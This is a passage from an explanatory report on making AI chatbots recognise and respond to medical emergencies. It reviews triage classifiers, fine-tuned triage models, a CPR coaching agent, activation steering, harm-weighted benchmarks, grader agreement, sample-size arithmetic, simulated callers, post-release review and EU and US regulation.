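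That is a poor result, but a detector would not necessarily miss half of all emergencies. Sorting messages into four levels is harder than picking out the most urgent, and all the models tested were small. Only 26 of the 300 test messages were emergencies, so each miss lowers the detection rate by nearly four percentage points. The researchers also dropped messages of fewer than 20 tokens (words or pieces of words), which would probably have excluded the 12-word message about the father.

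The study is more useful as a warning about training on unchecked labels from a model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled all the messages first, and when the two researchers checked the 300 in the test set, they changed 38% of the labels. BioBERT had learned from 700 labels that nobody had corrected. Trusting two models when they agree isn't safe either, because Zhou and Li found agreement reliable for self-care but not for cases needing review within 24 to 48 hours. They conclude that such models can help staff decide what to read first, but shouldn't work alone.

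### Training a small model on triage records

Hospitals have far more labelled cases than researchers can produce by hand, because nurses record an urgency level for nearly every patient. *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used about 117,000 records from an American children's hospital to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. On 353 other visits, the model disagreed with the nurse's rating 51.7% of the time before training and 25.9% afterwards. It took 0.16 seconds per child, which is fast enough to check every message before the main model starts writing.

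GPT-4o disagreed with the nurses more often, in 57.0% of cases, but most of its errors were on the cautious side. It rated a high-risk child as less urgent in 2.3% of all cases, compared with 6.3% for the trained model, and a less urgent child as high-risk in 27.6%, compared with 2.6%. GPT-4o therefore does less harm if missing a high-risk child is more than about six times as bad as a false alarm, and many clinicians would consider it even worse than that. The trained model might still do less harm if its threshold for rating a child high-risk were lowered, but total disagreement is the wrong figure for choosing between the two models.

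It is also unclear how many of the trained model's disagreements with the nurses were mistakes, because physicians who reviewed the first 100 cases agreed with the nurse in only 74. The model had learned to imitate the nurses at one hospital, including their errors.

The records also leave out some of the patients who matter most for a public chatbot. Aljohani and colleagues excluded children who came mainly for mental health problems and children who went straight to treatment, which removed most of the gravest emergencies. Every test case included vital signs and examination findings, which a parent at home usually can't supply.

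Giving the trained model passages from the triage handbook made it much worse. It then disagreed with the nurse in 66.2% of cases, nearly always by rating the child as more urgent. In the ALLMTS study, by contrast, guideline text accounted for most of the improvement, probably because GPT-5.2 is far better at interpreting text and received one complete guideline chosen for the complaint. Developers need to test the model with its source, because even a good model and a good source may not work well together.

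### Building an agent for one emergency

According to the Safar Center, the steps that general chatbots had left out guided the design of ChatCPR, an open-source CPR coaching agent based on dispatchers' training materials and best practice in resuscitation.

Dispatchers' materials are a sensible foundation because their scripts are already worded to guide an untrained person over the phone, whereas resuscitation guidelines are written for professionals. Someone must still update the agent when the guidelines change, and because the code is open, other groups can check whether it is up to date.

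Developers who build an agent this way can correct only the failures they have identified. If none of the simulated callers had mistaken snoring for breathing, the developers would have had no reason to add a line about it. They have to find new failures in real conversations. They also need to keep some cases back for testing, because an agent revised until it passes one set of scenarios may still fail on others.

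ChatCPR's larger limitation is that it helps only when somebody already suspects a cardiac arrest. The father's child, who is asking what is wrong, wouldn't think to open a CPR coach. A general chatbot would still need a detector to recognise the emergency before it could hand over to ChatCPR.

### Changing a model's internal activity

Fraile Navarro and colleagues found with the ChatGPT Health vignettes that some models write a reassuring reply even though their internal activity separates dangerous cases from harmless ones almost perfectly. Perhaps a developer can use this internal signal to correct the reply without retraining the model.

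Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried four ways of doing this in *Interpretability without actionability*, using 400 patient cases, 144 of which contained a hazard. Their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B, flagged 65 of the hazards (45%). A simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity separated the cases with hazards from those without, with an AUROC of 0.98.

For concept steering, they used a different model, Steerling-8B, which has thousands of built-in, labelled medical concepts that a user can turn up or down. In Qwen, they found internal features that were more active in hazardous cases, then held 20 of them at a high level. Activation patching and the "separator vector" both shift Qwen's internal state towards its average state in the hazardous cases it had detected. The table shows each method at its best reported setting.

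| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept steering | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Holding hazard features high | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Activation patching | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Separator vector | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Concept steering did more harm than good. Its result in the table came from turning off the hazard concepts, and changing random concepts worked about as well, so the corrections were probably a side effect of disturbing the model. Holding the hazard features high changed no outcomes. The separator vector did best, but it left 60 of the 79 missed hazards uncorrected. It also had to be applied strongly. At a tenth of the strength, it corrected five cases and made five others wrong.

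It is uncertain how many hazards Qwen originally missed, because software checked whether replies flagged them by searching for certain keywords. The software often overlooked warnings that referred to the patient in the third person, such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better keyword check, Qwen's detection rate rose from 45% to 73%, so it may have flagged about half of the 79 hazards counted as missed. Basu and colleagues argue that the keyword errors affect replies with and without the interventions equally. But an intervention that only changed "contact the patient's provider" to "call your doctor" would have counted as a correction. The hazards included privacy problems and missed prescriptions as well as emergencies.

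The results rule out these interventions as a safeguard for now, at least in small models. Larger models may respond differently, and retraining may work where changing the model's internal activity fails. Basu and colleagues also suggest leaving that activity alone and using the internal classifier to send doubtful cases to a human. A consumer chatbot has nobody on duty to review the case of the collapsed father, but the classifier could trigger a fixed reply instead. Only a developer with access to the model's internals can build this, which excludes most companies that rent a model from someone else.

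### How the methods compare

| Method | Speed | Coverage | Can someone trace an error? | Unusual cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric training | No added delay | Any topic | Hardly | May carry over, with no guarantee |
| Nurse's guideline | Several model calls before an answer | 314 adult guidelines | Yes, to a question and its answer | No answer, or a confident wrong one |
| Detector with fixed reply | A fraction of a second | Any message, but few fixed replies | The reply yes, the detection hardly | Misses what its training data lacked |
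| Agent for one emergency | Depends on the model | One emergency | Partly, through its source material | Needs something else to recognise them |
| Changing internal activity | Little added delay | Any topic, in principle | Hardly | Unreliable even on ordinary cases |

For cardiac arrest, choking and severe bleeding, the first line of the reply should come from a detector with a fixed reply, which is fast enough. A system that has to read the message, choose among 314 guidelines and answer every question in one of them is too slow. For a toothache or a rash, a few more seconds do no harm, so the system should use the guideline, which protects against over-triage.

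If ALLMTS sends a stroke patient to the family doctor, a nurse can trace the error to the question with the wrong answer and see whether the model misread the note or the guideline needs changing. A developer can respond to the same mistake in a rubric-trained model by adding a criterion and retraining it, but can't be sure what else the retraining will change.

Combining methods helps only if they fail on different messages. A detector and a chatbot that were both trained on textbook emergencies are likely to miss the same message, such as one from a person who feels fine and only asks about taking more paracetamol. A handwritten rule could catch that message, for instance by having the system ask about the dose whenever someone mentions extra painkillers. The rule would be crude and would bother many people who had taken only two tablets, but it wouldn't depend on the model detecting the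 danger.

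## How can its behaviour be tested before and after release?

Developers can't know whether a handwritten rule about painkillers catches the person with toothache, or how many other people it bothers, until they try it on a large number of messages. The same is true of every other way of handling emergencies. Testing also has to continue after release, because both the model and the first-aid guidelines change.

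### Choosing the cases

A test set should cover every kind of emergency the public is likely to ask about, including cardiac arrest, choking, severe bleeding, stroke, anaphylaxis, overdose, seizures and suicidal crises, in both adults and children. Each kind should include some textbook cases and some in which the danger is hard to recognise, because systems do much worse when the danger is less obvious.

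Each emergency query should also be paired with a similar one that isn't an emergency. The collapsed father could be paired with "my dad snores really loudly, is that bad", and the toothache with a query from someone who took two tablets at lunchtime. Without these pairs, a system that treats any mention of "snoring" as an emergency would pass.

A system can have high overall accuracy and still miss every emergency. If 50 of 1,000 test messages are emergencies, a system that never sends anyone to hospital is right 95% of the time. Developers should therefore report under-triage as a share of the emergencies, over-triage as a share of everything else, and wrong instructions as a share of the replies that contain first aid. They should also count omitted steps and harmful steps separately.

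### Wording, scripted answers and countries

Test messages should read as if a worried person had typed them, but rewriting a clinical case this way can change how urgent it is. In a study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, a doctor rejected eight patient-style rewrites. Four softened the signs of urgency, two blurred the timing of symptoms and test results, one switched the speaker to a relative, and one added "I don't have labs".

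Removing facts from test cases is also risky. The ChatGPT Health study made its symptoms-only cases by deleting the measurements and keeping the same correct answer. But someone who already knows they have type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose reading. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a realistic patient without one doesn't yet know they are diabetic, and that case may need a different answer.

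Every test case should have two versions that differ only in whether a relative plays down the symptoms. If adding "my husband says it's just a bug" changes the advice, the developer has found a fault without needing anyone to decide the correct level of care.

A test with several turns needs answers to the system's questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues call for scripts written in advance, and regard this as the most important missing experiment in the field. For the toothache, the script would hold one fixed sentence for each fact, such as the dose, the strength and the time of the last tablet, and "I don't know" for everything else. The tester would give a fact only if the system asked for it. Scoring the conversation both after the first reply and at the end is useful because some people in an emergency will never send a second message.

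Test cases translated into other languages need a native speaker to check them, since a phrase for agonal breathing can easily be mistranslated as ordinary heavy breathing. The right reply also depends on the country. For a choking toddler, the reply should give 999 in London, 911 in New York and 000 in Sydney, and it should recommend chest thrusts after the back blows only in Sydney.

### Scoring harm by its severity

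A test that only counts errors gives the same weight to omitting advice to call an ambulance as to omitting advice to use a cushion. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) introduced a benchmark that weights errors differently. It uses 100 cases drawn from written questions that family doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford, altered to protect the patients, and lists 4,249 actions a doctor might take in response. Three physicians rated each action from 1 to 9.

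Leaving out an action rated 9, which the patient badly needs, counts as a severe harm of omission. Recommending an action rated 1, which is very dangerous, counts as a severe harm of commission. Ratings of 8 and 2 mark moderate harms, 7 and 3 mild ones, and anything from 4 to 6 is a matter of judgement. An error counts as severe only if all three physicians rated it so.

Wu and colleagues tested 20 recent language models and four medical search tools, and found potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. They also scored an imaginary adviser who recommends nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases. This comparison matters because a system that gives no advice can appear harmless.

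For the father, "call 999" and "start compressions" would both rate 9, "put the phone on speaker" perhaps 7, and "give him some water" 1. The reply "Call emergency services immediately" would have one severe omission, because it leaves out compressions. A reply that suggested water would have a severe error however good the rest was, even though an ordinary rubric could score it above a better reply.

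The benchmark provides little evidence about emergencies handled by lay people. Its cases are puzzling but mostly not urgent, its questions come from doctors, and the score depends on which actions a reply includes, not their order. A 350-word reply that first mentions calling 999 near the end would lose no marks for the delay. The grading software also often counted an action as omitted when the reply had only implied it. "Do nothing" is too weak a comparison for a cardiac arrest because almost any reply would beat it. A reply that says only "call 999" would be a fairer comparison.

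Wu and colleagues combine the errors into one score by weighting mild, moderate and severe harms 1, 8 and 24. They chose these weights because the ranking of models stayed stable, not because clinicians thought a severe harm was 24 times as bad as a mild one. Developers who borrow the method should set the weights as they would a cost ratio, openly and with emergency clinicians.

Two of their other practices are worth copying. They kept 70% of the cases secret and showed that this could expose a model that had memorised the public 30%, because it did much worse on the rest. They also typed the original 100 cases by hand into some of the medical products. The products they had also tested through their programming interfaces all scored lower when the cases were typed in by hand. They ran the two rounds on slightly different dates, so updates may explain part of the gap, but a developer should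 test the version people use.

### Can the graders be trusted?

A test is only as reliable as the people or programs that mark it, and clinicians often disagree about urgency. They disagreed on more than a third of the psychiatric cases and about a quarter of the children's triage records described earlier.

AI graders appear more reliable when they check for specific actions than when they give overall scores. Wu and colleagues had three physicians label 1,410 actions as present, partly present or absent in a reply. Their software agreed with the physicians slightly more closely than the physicians agreed with each other, with a weighted kappa of 0.80 against 0.78. *No-Harm-Jury* (2026) cites a study by Nasser in which different AI judges hardly agreed on overall scores, although each was consistent with itself. Krippendorff's alpha between the judges was about 0.04, where 0 means chance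 agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

The judges may all identify what a reply contains but differ in how harshly they score it, which would explain these results. If so, a developer could use one judge to compare two versions of a system, but shouldn't rely on a pass mark such as "at least 4 out of 5". It is safer to ask narrow questions, such as whether the reply tells the user to call an ambulance now and whether anything comes before that instruction.

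Wu and colleagues' result is about medical actions, though, not urgency. In the ChatGPT Health replication, the AI judges disagreed about which level of care was recommended in 11.5% of the patient-style prose replies, and the correct level was itself in dispute. So clinicians should agree on the correct level for each case before anyone sees a reply. If they can't agree, the case can still be used to test first-aid instructions, but it shouldn't count towards the number of missed emergencies.

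### How many cases does it take?

Suppose a system misses a share p of all emergencies. The chance that it gets through n independent emergencies without a single miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest miss rate that a clean result leaves plausible, at 95% confidence, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

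If a system misses none of 30 test emergencies, this therefore shows only that it probably misses fewer than 10% of emergencies. Lowering that limit to 1% takes 300 test emergencies with no misses. Even a 1% miss rate would affect 300 people a week if 30,000 people a week brought emergencies to ChatGPT, as in the rough estimate at the start.

One miss doesn't have to end the exercise, but it makes the test longer. These are the numbers of emergencies needed to show a miss rate below 1%:

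| Misses found | Emergencies needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

The developer has to pick a row before starting, because anyone who keeps adding cases until the result looks good enough will eventually get a good result by luck.

A good system can also fail the test. One that misses 0.5% of emergencies, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 300 cases without a miss. A developer who wants to make the claim for each kind of emergency needs 300 cases of each. If the 300 were split evenly among ten kinds, a system that misses nearly one choking child in ten could still pass all 30 choking cases.

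Grading errors raise the upper limit on the miss rate further. If graders catch only 80% of misses and find none in 300 emergencies, the limit is 1.25% instead of 1%. Graders may also report misses that didn't happen, so a clinician should read every reply marked as a miss.

### Why 64 replies are not 64 cases

All of this assumes that the cases are independent. The 64 replies behind the ChatGPT Health study's headline figure were not, because they came from four vignettes, each written in 16 versions. A system that misjudges the asthma patient once will probably misjudge him again when the message changes his race or says he has no car, so each extra version adds little information.

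A standard correction estimates how many independent cases the replies are worth. If N replies come from cases with m versions each,

effective number = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where ρ, the intraclass correlation, is 0 if versions of one case are no more alike than different cases, and 1 if every version of a case gets the same result. Wu and colleagues, who wrote ten variants of each of their cases, found values of 0.5 to 0.85. If the same held for the ChatGPT Health vignettes, the 64 replies would be worth between about five and eight cases. Had the product made no mistakes on them, the simple formula would have put its miss rate below 5%. The corrected limit would be somewhere between a third and a half.

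Even that is generous, because the four vignettes describe only two patients. The correlations also come from a different kind of test, so the exact numbers don't matter much. Showing a 1% miss rate requires testing hundreds of different emergencies rather than rewordings of a few.

Testing variants of the same case is still the best way to find out what affects a system's advice. Wu and colleagues had specialists choose changes to each case that shouldn't affect the advice, such as an extra item of medical history, and every model did worse on the altered cases. The analysis should treat each case and its variants as one unit, as theirs does, to give a fair margin of error.

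Sending a model the same message several times can show whether some of its replies are more harmful than others. *IatroBench* (2026), a benchmark that scores the harm from what a medical reply leaves out on a scale from 0 to 4, includes 18 scenarios that each model answered five times. In one about harm reduction, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.2. Single replies get whole-number scores, so its five replies can't all have scored the same. But if a model gives a dangerous reply one time in 20, five runs have only a 23% chance of producing one.

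### Simulated callers

Scripts can't cover everything a frightened person might say, so some researchers have a language model play the caller. In *DispatchMAS*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) had one model play the caller and another the dispatcher. The researchers drew on 32 kinds of complaint and six kinds of caller, including the patient, a bystander, a relative and someone who barely speaks the dispatcher's language. Hospital records supplied the medical details, and five real 911 transcripts helped set the tone.

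Four physicians rated 100 of the simulated calls. The dispatcher gave advice in 91%, contacted the right other services in 94%, and told the caller to ring back if necessary in 97%. On the 20 calls that all four rated, agreement measured by Gwet's AC1, which works better than kappa when nearly every answer is yes, was above 0.70 on every question.

Li and colleagues conclude that the system simulates calls "with high fidelity", but all seven questions on the physicians' form are about the dispatcher, not whether the caller sounded real. The evidence that the caller was realistic is indirect. Software classified 46% of the caller's language as negative and found fear in 31% and sadness in 25%, but a simulated caller can sound frightened and still describe the symptoms far more clearly than a real caller would. None of the raters was a professional dispatcher, though dispatchers would be the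 best judges.

The caller model also worked from the same medical reference material as the dispatcher, and the dispatcher model had seen the same five transcripts. A real caller, such as a child who hears someone snoring, would not have a reference entry for cardiac arrest. Simulated patients were also a poor guide to human ones in the British trial of 1,298 people.

Simulated callers are good for finding faults but poor for estimating how common they are. Using them, Li and colleagues found that their own dispatcher sometimes asked too many questions or settled on the wrong complaint too early. A developer can run thousands of such calls overnight, have people read the worst ones, and turn each new kind of failure into a scripted test. To estimate how often failures occur, the developer should use the independent cases and volunteers who try to follow the instructions.

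### Testing again when something changes

A test result applies only to the version of the system that was tested. Yamin and colleagues found that models differ in how much weight they give to missed emergencies, and that this weight changes even with how much reasoning a model does before answering. An update meant to make replies faster could therefore also make them less cautious. Old versions also become unavailable, as the one in the Mount Sinai study did, so developers should keep a dated record of the model, its instructions, its search settings and its replies.

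Developers should rerun the whole test set whenever any part of the system changes, and compare the old and new versions case by case. If both versions miss ten emergencies, the totals match, but the new version may have fixed five of the old misses and introduced five new ones. The new misses deserve attention before release.

New guidelines change the correct answers even when the system stays the same, as happened with the American choking sequence in October 2025. Someone has to be responsible for updating the answer key on the day a guideline appears, or the test will mark outdated advice as correct.

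### Real conversations and incident reports

Real users will write things that no test designer thought of, so the developer also has to review what they sent. Reading conversations at random is impractical, because if one in 10,000 concerned an emergency, reviewers would have to read about three million to find 300.

Software can pick out likely emergencies for review, but if reviewers rely only on the system's own detector, they will never see the ones it missed. A second method that works differently can find some of them, for example by searching for later messages such as "we're at the hospital now", which also show how things turned out. A random sample of the remaining conversations is a weak check. If a sample of 3,000 contained no emergencies, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000 by the 3/n rule, or 10,000 emergencies in ten million conversations.

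These conversations are very private, and someone describing a friend's overdose may be admitting to a crime. Software should remove names, addresses and phone numbers before a person reads anything, and reviewers should see only as much as they need. Users should know that the review happens and be able to opt out. Removing the location can also remove the evidence that the system gave the wrong emergency number, but recording the country separately mostly solves this problem.

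The people harmed most are the least likely to press a feedback button. Relatives, hospitals, dispatch centres and poison centres therefore need a way to report incidents to a person who answers. A report should include the whole conversation where the user agrees, because in a case like the one behind the Winters lawsuit, the last message alone would explain very little.

Incident reports can reveal new kinds of failure. For each kind, the developer can write several new test cases to check that a fix works beyond the conversation that prompted it. The reports can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody knows how many incidents go unreported.

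### Trials with dispatch centres

Only a dispatch centre can see whether a system speeds up or delays real help. A trial could begin with recordings, as the ChatCPR study did. Next, the system could process live calls without showing anyone its output, so that researchers could count its misses and false alarms while callers got ordinary care. If it did well, some dispatchers could start using it in a randomised phase, with a rule agreed beforehand for stopping early.

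Trials of software that flags possible cardiac arrests in emergency calls need many calls, because most flagged calls may turn out not to be cardiac arrests, as happened in Copenhagen. Measuring survival would take many more, so time to recognition and time to first chest compression are more practical measures.

Testing a chatbot that people use before they ring emergency services requires a different study design. Once the ambulance crew has taken over, the dispatch centre could ask the caller whether they had consulted an AI system first and for how long. That would give a first estimate of the delay, although people who ask a chatbot may differ from those who ring at once. A fairer test would randomise the form of the reply, for example a six-line answer against the current one, and count how many users tap the call button and how soon. This trial would need approval from an ethics committee,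 and the researchers could not test a reply they already believed to be worse than the other.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts heavier duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, includes software that evaluates and classifies emergency calls, software that dispatches emergency services or sets their priorities, and "emergency healthcare patient triage systems".

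The duties for these uses do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start date as 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety laws. Compliance with official technical standards will count as evidence of meeting the duties, but only one standard, on quality management, had come out by October, so developers can't yet look up which tests a high-risk system will have to pass.

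In May, the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gave examples of systems it considers high-risk. They include software that sorts calls to 112, the European emergency number; an assistant that listens to calls and alerts the call-taker to signs of a life-threatening emergency, much as the Copenhagen tool did; and a chatbot that judges the urgency of messages to emergency mental health services. Software that only transcribes calls would not be classed as high-risk, nor would a simulator for training emergency crews, which is one of the uses Li and colleagues have in mind for theirs.

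General chatbots are harder to classify. Under the draft, if a company presents a system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its intended purpose includes those uses. An exclusion in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising contradicts it. A chatbot promoted for deciding whether to go to hospital could therefore count as high-risk. But the draft's medical examples concern emergency services, hospitals and other institutions, and the father's child is writing to none of these. The Commission hasn't said whether advice to someone at home is "patient triage" in the Act's sense. Its guidelines won't bind the courts even when final, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* notes that there is no formal timetable for adopting them.

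### The American line on time-critical advice

In the United States, the main question is whether the software is a medical device, which the Food and Drug Administration regulates. A 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals if they can check the basis of its advice themselves. In 2022 guidance, the agency excluded software for time-critical decisions from this exemption, because a professional in an emergency has no time to check. In the 2024 study of their treatment advice, GPT-4 and Llama-3 produced output that fell outside the exemption.

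The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients and relatives, but whether a chatbot counts as a medical device still depends on what its maker intends it to do. A company that sold the public an app for triaging chest pain would find it hard to argue that the app wasn't a medical device. The maker of a general chatbot can argue that it never intended the product for emergencies, even though people bring emergencies to it every day.
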